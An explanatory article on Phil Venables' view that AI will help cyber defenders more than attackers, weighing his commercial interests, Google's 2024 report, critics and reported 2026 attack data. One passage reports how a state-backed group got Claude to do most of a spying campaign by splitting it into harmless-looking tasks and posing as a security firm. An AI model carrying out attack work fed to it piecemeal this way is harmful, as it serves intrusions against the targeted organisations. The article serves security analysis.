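# Phil Venables on whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders

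## Who is Phil Venables, and what question is he answering?

Phil Venables is a British-born software engineer and security executive. From December 2020 to 2025 he was the first chief information security officer (CISO) of Google Cloud, which rents computing power and software to other organisations. A CISO is responsible for protecting an organisation's systems and data. Since 2023 Venables has argued in interviews, podcasts and posts that artificial intelligence (AI) will help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. In 2026 he still expected defenders to gain in the long run, but he had grown much more worried about what attackers could do with AI.

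### Career and commercial interests

Venables started out writing software for industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and machinery. He then "stumbled into" security by building cryptographic software for banks' high-value payments, he said in tl;dr sec's *Google Cloud CISO*, a 2025 interview for a security newsletter. In 1995 he put a traditional bank on the internet, one of the first to go online. He was later CISO at Standard Chartered and Deutsche Bank, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Cloud Hires Goldman Sachs Man as First CISO*, before becoming Goldman Sachs's first CISO, a job he kept for 17 years. Some biographies say 20 years, and the White House one gets that figure by including his later post as Goldman's chief operational risk officer.

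Sources also differ on when he started at Google. ISC2's conference biography, *Phil Venables*, lists him as Google Cloud's CISO "from 2000 to 2025". The first year is a misprint for 2020, the date on Google's author page, also titled *Phil Venables*. Infosecurity Magazine reported his arrival in December 2020.

In 2025 he gave up the CISO post and stayed on as a strategic security adviser to Google. On 25 April, Ballistic Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that funds only cybersecurity companies, announced that he had joined it as a venture partner. CRN's *Google Cloud's Phil Venables Among Notable Members* reported that he sat on the advisory board of BallisticX, a Ballistic venture, while he was still running security at Google Cloud.

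So he has had a commercial interest in AI for defence for as long as he has been making the argument. Google sells security products, many of which use AI, and Ballistic makes money if security start-ups do well. The interest and the argument sometimes appear in the same answer. In mid-2026, the host of Curiouser & Curiouser, a podcast from the AI security company Alice, asked him in the episode *The Former Google Cloud CISO's Take on AI* how AI was helping teams without much money or staff. He called it "a great democratizer of capability". His examples came from Ballistic's own investments. They included Armadin, whose AI agents stage continuous mock attacks on a customer's systems, and Above Security, which uses agents to watch for insider threats.

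That is a good reason to check his claims against evidence from people with less to sell, but it does not refute him. The same career gave him a close view of how large security teams use these tools, which few outsiders have. He also gives advice that does little to help an AI vendor. In the same podcast, he said that strong login checks, limited access rights and separated networks still protect against attackers who use AI, if organisations apply them consistently.

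### The defender's dilemma

The argument starts from an old saying in computer security, the defender's dilemma: an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender must succeed every time. Venables and Hansen (2024), in *How AI can strengthen digital security*, wrote that there had "never been a reliable way to tip that balance" and that AI could reverse it. (Royal Hansen was Google's vice president of engineering for privacy, safety and security.)

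A made-up example shows why the saying is so persuasive. Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 systems, and each has a 99.9% chance of withstanding attack for a year. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%, so an attacker gets into at least one system in nearly two years out of three. If each system's chance rises to 99.99%, the chance that all of them hold rises to about 90%. Small gains in consistency therefore help a defender a lot, but tired people are bad at being consistent across thousands of systems.

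The sum is too pessimistic because it counts every break-in as a final defeat. A defender who spots an intruder quickly can still prevent most of the harm. Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024), a report on how AI might reverse the dilemma, calls the usual phrases about it "poorly constructed and often over-simplified".

Google traced the dilemma to three causes:

- The internet's founding protocols moved data reliably but did little to establish who was sending it, and engineers have needed decades to add security afterwards.
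- Software keeps getting more complex. Developers cope by adding layers that hide the complexity, and each new layer brings flaws of its own.
- Attackers can concentrate on one target while defenders must cover everything. Most organisations worth attacking have no IT staff at all, let alone security staff, and an attacker who finds a flaw in common software can keep it secret for years.

AI will make both attackers and defenders more capable, so the dispute is over which side gains more. For example, both can use the same program to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. AI favours defenders if, once both sides have it, successful attacks are rarer or less harmful than they would have been without it, and favours attackers if such attacks are more common or more harmful.

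The answer may differ between organizations and over time. A bank with hundreds of security staff and a building firm with none may fare very differently against the same attacker. A wave of newly discovered flaws can also do harm for a year or two before repairs catch up, even if software ends up safer. Venables' position depends heavily on this difference between the short run and the long run.

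The question is still open. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported a warning from Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. But Martin also noted that software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate, and nobody had yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

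### Three matters that Venables separates

People who talk about "AI and security" often mean quite different things, and in the 2026 podcast Venables began by pulling them apart.

1. **The security of AI.** When an organisation puts AI to work in its business, somebody has to make sure that it does so safely and legally.
2. **AI for security.** Defenders can use AI as a tool, for example to check software for flaws or in security operations, the daily work of detecting, investigating and responding to attacks.
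3. **AI's effect on the whole threat landscape.** Here he put the flood of vulnerabilities that AI models are finding, the spread of fake workers, content and brands, and industrialised attacks, which automation makes cheap enough to run against many more targets.

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on the second and third. A customer chatbot that leaks account details is a serious problem for a bank, but it is little evidence of which side AI helps overall. The separation is imperfect because an AI security tool needs deep access to the systems it protects, which makes it a target too.

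A year earlier, in the tl;dr sec interview, he had described a simpler "dual mission" for security teams: to use AI to improve their own work, and to manage the risks of their organisation's use of it. He did not list the wider landscape separately. By 2026, he said, it had dominated the headlines for months.

### Google's report of February 2024

Google published *Secure, Empower, Advance* on 16 February 2024, in time for that year's Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. Of the texts directly connected to Venables, it makes the longest case that AI helps defenders. The report names no author and does not mention Venables, but he co-signed the post that launched it. Venables and Snyder (2024) returned to the report later that month in the newsletter *Cloud CISO Perspectives*. Venables wrote only the introduction, and Charley Snyder, Google's head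 of security policy, made the argument. It is fair to treat the report as his employer's position, which Venables publicly endorsed, but unwise to quote its sentences as his.

The central claim is that AI "affords the best opportunity to upend the Defender's Dilemma". Google gave two main reasons. The first is that AI can keep track of systems too complex for people to understand fully, and this complexity is one cause of the dilemma. The second is that AI can spread expertise. Google reasoned that every attacker has at least some skill, while many of the organisations under attack have none, so a tool that gives each organisation the equivalent of a competent expert should help defence more than offence.

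The second reason only holds if small organisations get the tools. Google's answer was to build AI into the browsers, devices and cloud platforms these organisations already use. Google also said that defenders have more security data to train models on than attackers do, but called this advantage "tenuous". This is similar to what the next section calls the context advantage, Venables' claim that defenders gain more because they can give AI their own organisation's data.

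The proposals came under the three verbs of the title:

- *Secure*: build AI security tools safely from the start, and set limits and human oversight for those that act on their own, in proportion to the risk.
- *Empower*: let companies go on training models on public data, pool security data between organisations, and avoid rules that keep AI out of critical infrastructure or let users opt out of AI security checks.
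- *Advance*: put more research into defending with AI, since most published work demonstrates attacks.

Several of these would also be good for Google's business. The company asked governments to update their purchasing rules so that AI security products face fewer delays, and Snyder wrote that organisations using cloud services would particularly benefit.

How much of this had already happened? The report does contain measurements, and these are the main ones:

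| Task | Result that Google reported |
|---|---|
| Spotting malicious scripts | Up to 70% better detection than traditional methods alone |
| Filtering spam in Gmail | 38% better detection, and over 19% fewer false alarms |
| Writing up security incidents | 51% less time, with higher quality |
| Repairing bugs that automated error-checking tools had found | 15% fixed by Google's Gemini model, amounting to hundreds of bugs |
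| Fuzz testing, which means finding flaws by feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs | Up to 30% more code covered, across more than 120 projects |

These are useful gains, and the bug repairs look more impressive given how many such bugs a company of Google's size finds each year. But Google was measuring its own products and staff, and "up to" gives the best case rather than the usual one. More importantly, every row measures how well a defender does a task, not what attackers gained over the same period, so the numbers cannot show that the balance moved.

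The rest, which is much the larger part, is forecast. Google described a "digital immune system" in which AI would find flaws, write repairs and install them without waiting for people, but conceded that complete self-healing networks "are not a reality" and that reversing the dilemma was "by no means assured". An appendix compares a "current state" with a hoped-for "future state" under six headings, including detection, computing power and data.

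Venables himself has since cast doubt on at least one of those hopes. In Google's future state, attackers have worse access to AI than defenders do, but in 2026 he told Curiouser & Curiouser that anybody who relied on restricting advanced models would be disappointed, because "everybody's going to have this capability".

### Where and when he has made the case

His main statements on AI, attackers and defenders are spread over three years:

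- 21 August 2023: an episode of Cloud Security Podcast (2023), Google's own show.
- March 2024: an interview with the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive.
- Spring 2025: interviews recorded in San Francisco during the RSA conference, a large annual gathering of the security industry, including the one with tl;dr sec.
- February 2026: a post on his personal blog.
- Mid-2026: the Alice podcast, *Curiouser & Curiouser*.

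Venables's well-known line "I'm short-term pessimistic, long-term optimistic" does not belong on the list because he was talking about security in general, not AI. It is the headline quotation of SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud CISO Phil Venables*, the transcript of a conversation at a 2024 conference, and the published interview does not mention AI. The interviewer had asked whether the job had become unmanageable. Venables expected several more painful years because most organisations still run decades' worth of technology from a time when security was not a priority, but he was hopeful because they are gradually replacing it with systems that have security built in.

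His 2024 forecast is easy to confuse with a similar one he made two years later about AI and software flaws, when he said the short term was quite worrying but the outcome might be good in the end. The two forecasts have different grounds. The 2024 one depends on companies replacing their old systems, and it could come true even if AI gave defenders no advantage.

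## Why does he expect AI to help defenders more?

Venables' main reason is that defenders can give an AI model their organisation's own data and attackers cannot (the context advantage). He made the case most fully in March 2024, when he told Cybersecurity Dive that this was "exactly the asymmetry in the favor of the defender".

### The context advantage

The argument has four steps:

1. A developer trains a general AI model on a very large body of data, then trains it further on threat data and security knowledge. Engineers call this further training fine-tuning.
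2. An organisation fine-tunes the model again on its own data and adds its staff's expertise. The result, Venables said, is a "perfect assistant to the whole of the environment".
3. An attacker does not have that data and "has to be generic across everything".
4. An attacker who did have all of it would not need to attack, "because they've already won".

Suppose an account in a firm's finance department copies a large database at three in the morning. A general model can only flag this as suspicious, but a model with access to the firm's records can check whether the same job has run every Sunday for two years, or whether the account belongs to somebody who left last month. An attacker outside the firm doesn't know either of these things, and may not know that the database exists.

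The fourth step is too quick. The data that helps a defender most, such as network maps, activity logs and lists of who can open what, is usually not what an attacker wants in the end. A criminal who stole the network map would still have to break in, but would find it much easier. Attackers also learn as they go, and one who gets into a single mailbox can have an AI read ten years of messages. Google's later version of the argument is more careful on this point. deSouza (2026), in *How AI leverages deep context as the defender's advantage*, wrote that attackers have "little enterprise context upon entry", which leaves room for them to pick it up afterwards. (Francis deSouza is Google Cloud's chief operating officer.)

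Some attacks need hardly any inside knowledge. A method of breaking into a common program works at any company that has not fixed the flaw. So the context advantage should be largest against an intruder who has to navigate a complicated network, and smallest against one who tries the same method on everyone.

Venables has since changed his account of how the data reaches the model, but not his 2024 claim about who holds it. Retraining a model whenever a network changes is slow and expensive. In 2025 he described a fine-tuned model that also looks up the organisation's own templates. In 2026 he told Curiouser & Curiouser that the key was a "context graph", a growing map of an organisation's systems that a model uses to make better decisions. His example was a company in Ballistic's portfolio that builds such a map to help customers decide which vulnerabilities to fix first.

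### The forecast and its early signs

Cybersecurity Dive reported that Venables expected defenders to gain a significant advantage within three to five years, or between March 2027 and March 2029, though his quoted words, "medium to long term", were less specific. It also reported his view that models trained on threat data and an organisation's own data could make security teams at least ten times more capable and productive. He gave no baseline for this figure and no way to measure it.

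He cautioned that there was "clearly a long way to go" in getting organisations to adopt AI and connect it to their systems, which takes expertise that many of them lack. Many also had unfixed basic vulnerabilities. He thought that AI usually works best alongside a person.

Venables named three early signs that defenders were pulling ahead:

- Security teams get more done.
- They can watch more of their systems with the same people and tools.
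- They deal faster with a new threat or vulnerability once it is known.

He thought that if these three signs appeared, fewer attacks and incidents would almost certainly follow. But the signs, like the measurements in Google's 2024 report, cover only the defender, so they aren't enough to support that conclusion. Suppose a company installs fixes 20 days after a flaw becomes public, and attackers need 30 days to start using it. The company is protected ten days before they are ready. If AI cuts the company's time to ten days and the attackers' to five, the company is twice as fast but exposed for five days. The signs are still worth watching because a security team can measure them long before it can tell whether break-ins have become rarer, but they need to be paired with a measure of what attackers can do.

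### What Google's security teams did with AI

By spring 2025 Venables could describe AI at work in Google's own security operations. He gave tl;dr sec these examples:

- Models take apart malicious programs that people upload to VirusTotal, a very large malware database, and turn the results into new detection rules for Google's security product.
- Staff can search huge stores of data by asking in plain language, where they once had to write a script. Google has a model for security work, SecLM, which it fine-tuned on its own threat intelligence.
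- Analysts feed videos by hackers and activists into NotebookLM, a Google research tool, and get back a report on any new techniques, which can save hours.
- A threat intelligence team used AI to analyse the résumés of North Koreans who were getting IT jobs at foreign companies, in order to work out who was behind the applications.
- The team that detects and responds to attacks has a model write up its incidents. Over a long comparison, reviewers preferred the model's reports to those that people wrote.

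These are Venables' own accounts, given while he was still advising Google, and they include almost no figures. He did not say how many incident reports the reviewers compared, how often they chose the model's, or how accurate the malware analysis was. The only number he gave for Google's security work was for AI-assisted fuzz testing. An earlier Google report, from February 2024, did measure the time saved on write-ups.

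Even if the examples are accurate, they are better evidence that AI saves defenders time than that defenders have an advantage in data. Hackers' videos are often public, and an attacker could summarise them with the same tool. The incident reports do rely on private records, as does a use of AI that Venables thought people underrated, which is having a model set up new databases and servers to fit an organisation's own security standards.

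Venables put particular weight on small savings. He said people look for one transformation and neglect the 20 or 30 little improvements that together can make a team ten times as productive. To do ten times as much work in the same hours, a team has to cut the time its work takes by 90%. That would take 30 improvements that each save 3% of the team's total working time, or 20 that each save 4.5%. Halving the time spent on incident reports, for example, would save that much only if the team had been spending 6% to 9% of its time writing them. A team with a lot of repetitive work might manage a tenfold gain, but the figure is best read as enthusiasm until somebody publishes a measurement.

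### Small organisations

Google, which has thousands of engineers, found many of these uses by letting staff experiment and then copying what worked. A firm with one overworked IT manager cannot do that. In 2026, Venables said small organisations could instead buy the expertise as AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal and choose their own steps.

He told Curiouser & Curiouser that most organisations want to be more secure, but either cannot afford it or do not know how. An organisation that cannot afford a security team has nobody to explain what protections it needs, and cannot afford those protections either. Continuous mock attacks, insider-threat monitoring and a well-drilled incident team used to be available mainly to large organisations because they took so many skilled people, but they will cost less if AI agents do most of the work.

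Besides Armadin and Above Security, he named a third company that his firm backs, BreachRx, whose software helps organisations coordinate their response to an incident and disclose it. He gave no customer results for any of the three, so these examples of what investors hope to sell don't show what small organisations have gained.

Venables's reasoning is plausible and close to Google's 2024 point about spreading expertise. But he spoke of agents that "augment a small team", and many organisations have no team to augment. Somebody also has to fix the weaknesses that a mock attack finds. Heaton (2026) made this objection on behalf of small businesses in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, arguing that an AI product does not get a change approved or free up the budget to replace an old server. Heaton, who runs a technology consultancy, advised small businesses to install updates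 within days and to know which of their systems can be reached from the internet. A consultancy has its own reasons to recommend advice over products, but Venables gives much the same advice about basic controls.

### Shortridge, Betz and Miessler

In 2023 Kelly Shortridge, a senior principal engineer at the cloud company Fastly, called generative AI "a solution in search of a problem, especially in cybersecurity". Cybersecurity Dive later set the remark beside Venables' forecast, but Shortridge was talking about the technology in general, not answering him. Shortridge instead favored using modern software engineering, which defenders already have, to build systems that keep working when something goes wrong.

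The remark about generative AI is now outdated. Betz (2026) writes in *The 4 lessons that guided AI Threat Defense* that a team with several AI models can find thousands of vulnerabilities in hours or minutes, which used to take a good security team months or years. Shortridge's point about the alternative has held up better. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), which argues against trying to "fight AI with AI", gives the example of WannaCry, malicious software that spread by itself to between 3 and 16 million computers in 2017, without any generative AI. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and organisations that had installed it did not need a more sophisticated defence.

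In March 2024, Chris Betz, the CISO of Amazon Web Services, told Cybersecurity Dive that it was too early to say which side generative AI would favour. But he also said that attackers "don't have that rich data about the people that they're attacking", and that this might give defenders an advantage. He and Venables therefore agreed about why AI might favour defenders, but disagreed about whether anyone could yet know that this advantage would outweigh what attackers gained.

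Betz moved to Google in 2025 and is now Google Cloud's CISO. In June 2026 he wrote that AI had created "a significant advantage for defenders", who have "the full business context that adversaries lack". The models had improved enormously in those two years, which is a good reason to change one's mind. He had also joined a company with a commercial interest in this argument, and outsiders can't tell how much each change influenced him.

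Betz told Poireault (2026), in *Google Cloud's New CISO Chris Betz on Integrating AI in Cyber Defenses*, that a good AI defence needs the security expert first, then the harness, then the model. The harness is the software that supplies a model with tools, information and checks. Betz would take a weaker model with a good expert and harness over the best model without them. His ranking supports Venables, since it puts more weight on what an organisation adds than on a model that everybody can get. But it also means that a skilled attacker with a good harness will do better than the word "generic" suggests.

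Google has since used the context advantage as a selling point. deSouza reported that the bank Morgan Stanley had cut its average time to detect threats by 99.9%, from 45 minutes to "90 seconds or less". A fall from 45 minutes to 90 seconds is about 97%, and a 99.9% cut would bring the average to under three seconds. The figure also covers a whole package of tools, so it is impossible to tell from it how much of the gain came from the bank's own data.

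Daniel Miessler, a security writer, made the context argument before Venables' 2024 interview but was more pessimistic about the near future. In *Who Will AI Help More—Attackers or Defenders?* (July 2023), Miessler argued that the side that can see and keep in mind the most about the target will win. He expected defenders to have the better picture eventually. But AI could not yet make sense of a whole company's networks, applications, users and policies, while attackers could start automating at once with public information. He therefore expected attackers to lead for three to five years, and for longer against less advanced defenders, though he called the range a guess.

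The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted this forecast in October 2025 and added "I agree", in Schneier on Security's *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*. Miessler's period began in July 2023 and ends between July 2026 and July 2028, though readers of Schneier's post could easily count the years from 2025.

That overlaps heavily with Venables' window of 2027 to 2029. Both expected defenders to be ahead by the end of the decade, and for the same reason. Miessler was much plainer about the harm of waiting, and he added that defenders have the advantage only where the target has an AI system that fully understands its environment. Everywhere else, the advantage goes back to the attacker. On this view, defenders will take the lead at different times, and a large bank might do so years before its suppliers.

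In September 2026 Miessler added a note to the old post. He now thinks the main reason attackers have the edge is the bureaucracy that defenders have to work in. In 2023 his explanation was that the technology was not ready.

### Can defenders let AI act on what it knows?

Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a similar argument that same month. He opened the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* with a saying by security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker can find out whether a method of breaking in works by trying it. Automated systems are good at such problems because they can keep trying until something succeeds.

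Defenders rarely get such a clear signal. They also work on live systems that other people depend on. Martin reported Chismon's examples of a fix that knocks out a company's remote access and a firewall rule that stops part of the business from working. Either could cause the disruption the defender was trying to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon wrote that some board members would see little difference between an attack and a botched defence.

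This is the most serious objection to the context advantage because it holds even if everything Venables says about data is true. A defender may know far more than the attacker and still be slower to act. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) likewise lists defenders' heavier bureaucracy and need for reliability among the asymmetries that favour attackers.

The delay also limits how much AI can raise productivity. Suppose a security team spends a quarter of its time getting approval for changes and waiting for a safe moment to make them. If AI did everything else instantly, the team would be four times as productive, not ten.

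One of Venables' own stories supports the same conclusion. He told tl;dr sec that an earlier employer had to upgrade the encryption in a directory server, which keeps track of users and what they can reach. The change was "literally just flicking a switch", but other login systems needed upgrading first, and then file systems, a database and many applications. Staff had to work on every system in the company, and it took 18 months. An AI with a complete map of those systems might have identified all the necessary upgrades on the first day and written many of the changes. People would still have had to test them and decide when to risk an outage.

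Chismon's argument applies to some defensive work more than others. A software maker can test a repair before releasing it, and can get quite a clear signal by checking whether the old attack still succeeds. Google goes further on its own systems. Betz described "constant autonomous patching with human review", with ways to reverse a change that goes wrong. He also found that giving the model context was the key to faster, more trusted repairs. So context can make it safer to let AI act, as well as helping it to understand. But few organisations have Google's control over their software, and a hospital running other companies' products on old machines cannot easily copy this approach.

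Chismon also supports using AI. He recommended starting with low-risk uses such as summarising threat intelligence, and his agency is building an AI system, Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses across government networks. Under the NCSC's guidance, defenders should judge each use by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Most of Venables' 2025 examples would easily meet these criteria, because the AI in them reads, searches or writes for a person. If an incident report is wrong, somebody can correct it, and no system goes down. Venables' evidence therefore comes mostly from work where Chismon would also expect AI to help.

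Venables has become similarly cautious. In 2024 he thought security analysis generally avoided the risks of a general chatbot, although staff had to tune its output carefully. By 2026 he was discussing agents that act, and he told Curiouser & Curiouser that organisations should not rely on them to behave well. A model may answer the same question differently each time, while payments and health systems need "absolute determinism". He would put fixed limits around the agent, much as banks use independent circuit breakers to stop a trading program that goes wrong. He said companies "still have to architect" those controls. Until they do, defenders will benefit from their data mainly in work where a person makes the final change.

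## What does he think attackers will do with AI?

In March 2024 Venables thought most attackers had little reason to use AI. By mid-2026 he thought they were using it to attack on a far larger scale, and this worried him more than the large number of newly found software flaws. He used much the same reasoning about attackers' costs and profits both times.

### Why attackers could ignore AI in 2024

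Venables told Cybersecurity Dive that attackers had made so little use of AI because they hadn't needed it, which he called a "slightly cynical reason." He described them as "rational economic actors" who would not do a lot of new work while their old techniques succeeded every day. A gang that gets into companies with stolen passwords has little to gain from spending months on a cleverer method. His explanation matched the evidence at the time, since researchers had not yet seen attackers use generative AI to improve their operations substantially.

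The exception was phishing, which means tricking people by message into giving up access, money or information. Most people ignore these messages, so the attacker needs to send many convincing ones. AI can write any number of fluent messages for almost nothing. Venables called this the "perfect use case".

Attackers' success with old techniques explains why they were in no hurry to use AI, but not why they would stay away from it for long. Even a profitable business will switch to a cheaper method if that raises its profits.

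### "Overhyped", for the moment

In spring 2025 tl;dr sec asked Venables which uses of AI in security were overrated. He said advanced use by attackers, such as finding new forms of vulnerability or chaining several attacks together, was probably overhyped "at the moment". He cited a Google threat intelligence report on how groups from North Korea, Russia, China and Iran had used some of Google's public AI services. They were writing better phishing emails, faking videos and voices, and otherwise using AI to get more done, like everybody else.

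That is good evidence of what these groups did on Google's services, but weaker evidence of what they did elsewhere. A group with a promising new method has good reason to develop it on a model it runs itself, where no AI company can monitor its work.

Venables hedged, saying "I think it will come." He added that people should be sad that attackers didn't need advanced AI, because this meant basic methods were still working.

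It came within five months of Venables' interview. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and in November it reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model to do 80% to 90% of the work. The group got Claude to do this by splitting the campaign into small tasks that looked harmless and by posing as a security firm. The group got into only a few of its targets, and Claude sometimes produced passwords that did not work.

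Other accounts date the change to about the same time. *Security complacency meets frontier AI the coming collapse* puts the first attacks by AI agents in the third quarter of 2025, along with the first AI-powered ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. In October 2025, Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argued that AI agents could now rival and sometimes surpass elite human hackers.

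So Venables' judgement was defensible when he made it, but out of date by the autumn. He had also been looking for new kinds of attack, whereas the group that Anthropic caught used mostly ordinary hacking tools that anyone can download. Its operation was new in how little of the work people had to do.

### Remedies for phishing and fakes

Venables did not think that defenders needed AI to deal with AI-written phishing. He recommended login methods that cannot be phished.

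An ordinary password offers no protection once somebody has typed it into a fake website. A six-digit code from a phone is only a little better, because the attacker can pass it to the real site within seconds. A passkey or a physical security key works differently:

1. The real website sends the user's device a fresh challenge.
2. The device signs the challenge with a secret key that never leaves it.
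3. The browser includes the address of the site the user is actually visiting in what the device signs.
4. The real website rejects any signature that carries another address.

Even a user who is completely fooled by a phishing email therefore has no password or code to give away. AI can make the email more persuasive, but that does not help the attacker get past this check.

To counter faked voices and videos, Venables recommended better business checks, with "a little bit" of deepfake detection. Suppose a finance clerk gets a video call from the chief executive, who wants an urgent payment. Detection software has to distinguish real video from fakes that keep improving. A company can instead require a second person to approve the payment and call the chief executive back on a number it already has, which works equally well however convincing the fake is.

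The two remedies depend on each other. In 2026 Google Cloud described attackers who clone executives' voices from speeches and earnings calls, then use them to pressure help-desk staff into handing over the executives' logins. Even excellent passkeys won't help a company much if its help desk will reset a login for anyone who sounds like the boss. Google's figures put voice phishing at 23% of cloud-related security incidents, but that covers all voice phishing, with or without AI.

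By 2026 Venables saw fakes as a wider problem. He told Curiouser & Curiouser that they were driving a "quest for authenticity" among consumers and governments as well as businesses. His 2025 remedies help much less with this wider problem, because a company's payment checks don't protect a shopper who buys from a convincing copy of its website.

### Industrialised attacks

In the same podcast, Venables said people were paying too little attention to attackers' use of AI to industrialise their work. Attackers have always had more targets than they could deal with, and he said AI could let them mount 10 or 100 times as many attacks.

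He said the security industry's "dirty secret" was that far more vulnerabilities had gone unexploited than exploited. Most organisations could have been victims, but no attacker had got round to them. *Security complacency meets frontier AI* calls such targets "secure-by-apathy".

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) likewise concludes that a shortage of human labour has held attackers back, because there are more vulnerabilities than they have the capacity to exploit. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin notes that in 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added about 240 flaws to its list of those that attackers were known to be using, while about 4,000 flaws received the highest severity rating. The comparison is rough, because CISA can only list a flaw if somebody has noticed an attack that uses it, and a severe flaw is not always easy to use or worth using.

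A made-up example shows how the economic reasoning of 2024 leads to the conclusion of 2026. Suppose breaking into a small firm takes a criminal 40 hours, and the criminal could earn $50 an hour doing something else. The attack then costs $2,000 in lost earnings. If it works one time in ten and brings in $10,000 when it does, it brings in $1,000 on average, so the criminal leaves the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the average profit is $900 and the firm is worth attacking, even though its defences are no worse and the criminal is no more skilled.

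Venables could therefore keep his view of attackers as rational while changing his mind about what AI would do for them. In 2024 he treated AI mainly as a new technique that attackers could do without, because their old ones worked. In 2026 he expected them to use it to run old and new techniques against many more organisations.

A human attacker who fails to get into a company will usually move on to an easier one, but Venables pointed out that an attacker with AI can keep "hammering away" at low cost until, say, a new flaw comes to light or an employee makes a mistake. He also expected AI to help attackers make money from more of their break-ins, though he did not explain how. Making money may be harder to automate, since somebody still has to negotiate ransoms and launder the proceeds.

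A recent case shows how much one person can now do with AI. In *Two Dudes and a GPU*, abcbyd cites a February 2026 Bloomberg report about a hacker who used Claude, and to a lesser extent ChatGPT, to attack Mexican government bodies. But one case doesn't show how common such attacks are, and Venables gave no source for his figure of 10 or 100 times.

### Have attacks increased?

For most of 2026 the evidence was thin. In February, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike had seen attacks that use AI nearly double in a year. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks. The count would also rise if criminals sent no more phishing emails than before but started using AI to write them.

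Sceptics also had good arguments. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Saxe pointed out that attackers had only gradually taken up some AI tools that were already almost free and easy to use. If cheaper tools automatically led to more attacks, the rise should already have been visible.

MalwareTech updated Venables' 2024 argument in September 2026. Criminals can already rent malicious software, phishing campaigns and access to company networks from other criminals. Most of these services are cheaper and work better than anything the renters could build and run with AI, so a rational criminal will rent. Martin reported that, as of that month, attacks had still not risen in step with software fixes.

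That finding is now out of date. On 24 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. The attackers were using agent software built by security testers for mock attacks, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

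This weakens MalwareTech's argument. Renting beats AI when a criminal has to build the AI system first, but these programs come ready-made.

Six days later, BNN Bloomberg's *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reported on a Reuters survey of 16 technology, insurance and incident-response firms. Most said breaches rose dramatically in October, and many put the rise at 30% to 100%. Guy Segal, the chief executive of the Israeli firm Sygnia, said the company turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance the same day.

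The survey is compatible with Venables's forecast but does not confirm it. A rise of 30% to 100% means at most twice as many breaches, while he predicted 10 or 100 times as many attempts, most of which fail. If attackers try ten times as often and each attempt is a fifth as likely to succeed, breaches double.

The survey also has weaknesses. Some firms compared October with October 2025, and others compared it with the rest of 2026. Many of the firms sell help to victims, and in a frightening month companies report things they might otherwise have ignored. Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, saw requests to investigate breaches triple, but those breaches were only suspected.

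The NCSC has no product to sell, although it gave no figures. Its account and the survey together make a real increase very likely, but they don't show how much of it is due to AI. Venables deserves some credit for stressing scale several months earlier.

### Why basic controls still work

The NCSC also found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good standard practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. Venables had given the same advice in mid-2026, listing strong logins, limited access, separated networks and binary authorization, which lets a computer run only programs its owner has approved.

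These controls work against AI because they don't depend on outwitting the attacker. No model, however capable, can guess the secret key inside a passkey, and a model that takes over an account with access to only three folders can open only those three. Attackers with AI can still look for places where somebody forgot to apply a control. Venables expected them to be "relentless" in finding the one misconfigured system, so he said organisations had to be much more consistent.

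This example, which is not Venables's, shows how much trying more systems helps an attacker. Suppose 5 of a company's 1,000 systems are misconfigured, and an attacker tries different systems at random. An attacker who tries 20 systems has about a 10% chance of hitting at least one of the five. With 200 tries, the chance rises to about 67%.

| Misconfigured systems | 20 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|
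| 5 | About 10% | About 67% |
| 1 | 2% | 20% |

If the company repairs four of the five mistakes, an attacker who tries 200 systems still has a 20% chance of getting in. That is twice the risk the company faced before the repairs, when attackers tried only 20. An attacker who tries all 1,000 will certainly find the last mistake. The company therefore also needs controls that limit the damage after a break-in, such as separated networks and limited access rights.

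More tries also give the defender more chances to notice the attacker. The NCSC found that the current attack programs are noisy and easy to detect, though it warned that future ones might not be. If the company has a 1% chance of spotting each try, it has about an 18% chance of noticing an attacker who makes 20 and an 87% chance of noticing one who makes 200. The extra chances only help if somebody is watching and can respond in time.

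Many organisations have nobody to do this, so those that most need Venables' advice will often find it hardest to follow. Suppliers can help by making the safe setting the default. Venables told tl;dr sec that when Google Cloud began shipping more products with security features switched on, about 99.5% of customers left them on, even though some of the changes could break their existing systems. Google Cloud also required stronger login checks for administrators, and met less resistance than some of his colleagues had feared.

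## Does AI that finds software flaws help defenders or attackers?

In spring 2025 Venables told tl;dr sec that AI had "probably" raised Google's fuzz testing coverage by over 30%. Coverage is the share of a program's code that the test inputs run. Engineers need a small connecting program, called a harness, for each part of the code they want to test. Google had AI write some of these harnesses, so its tests reached code they had previously missed.

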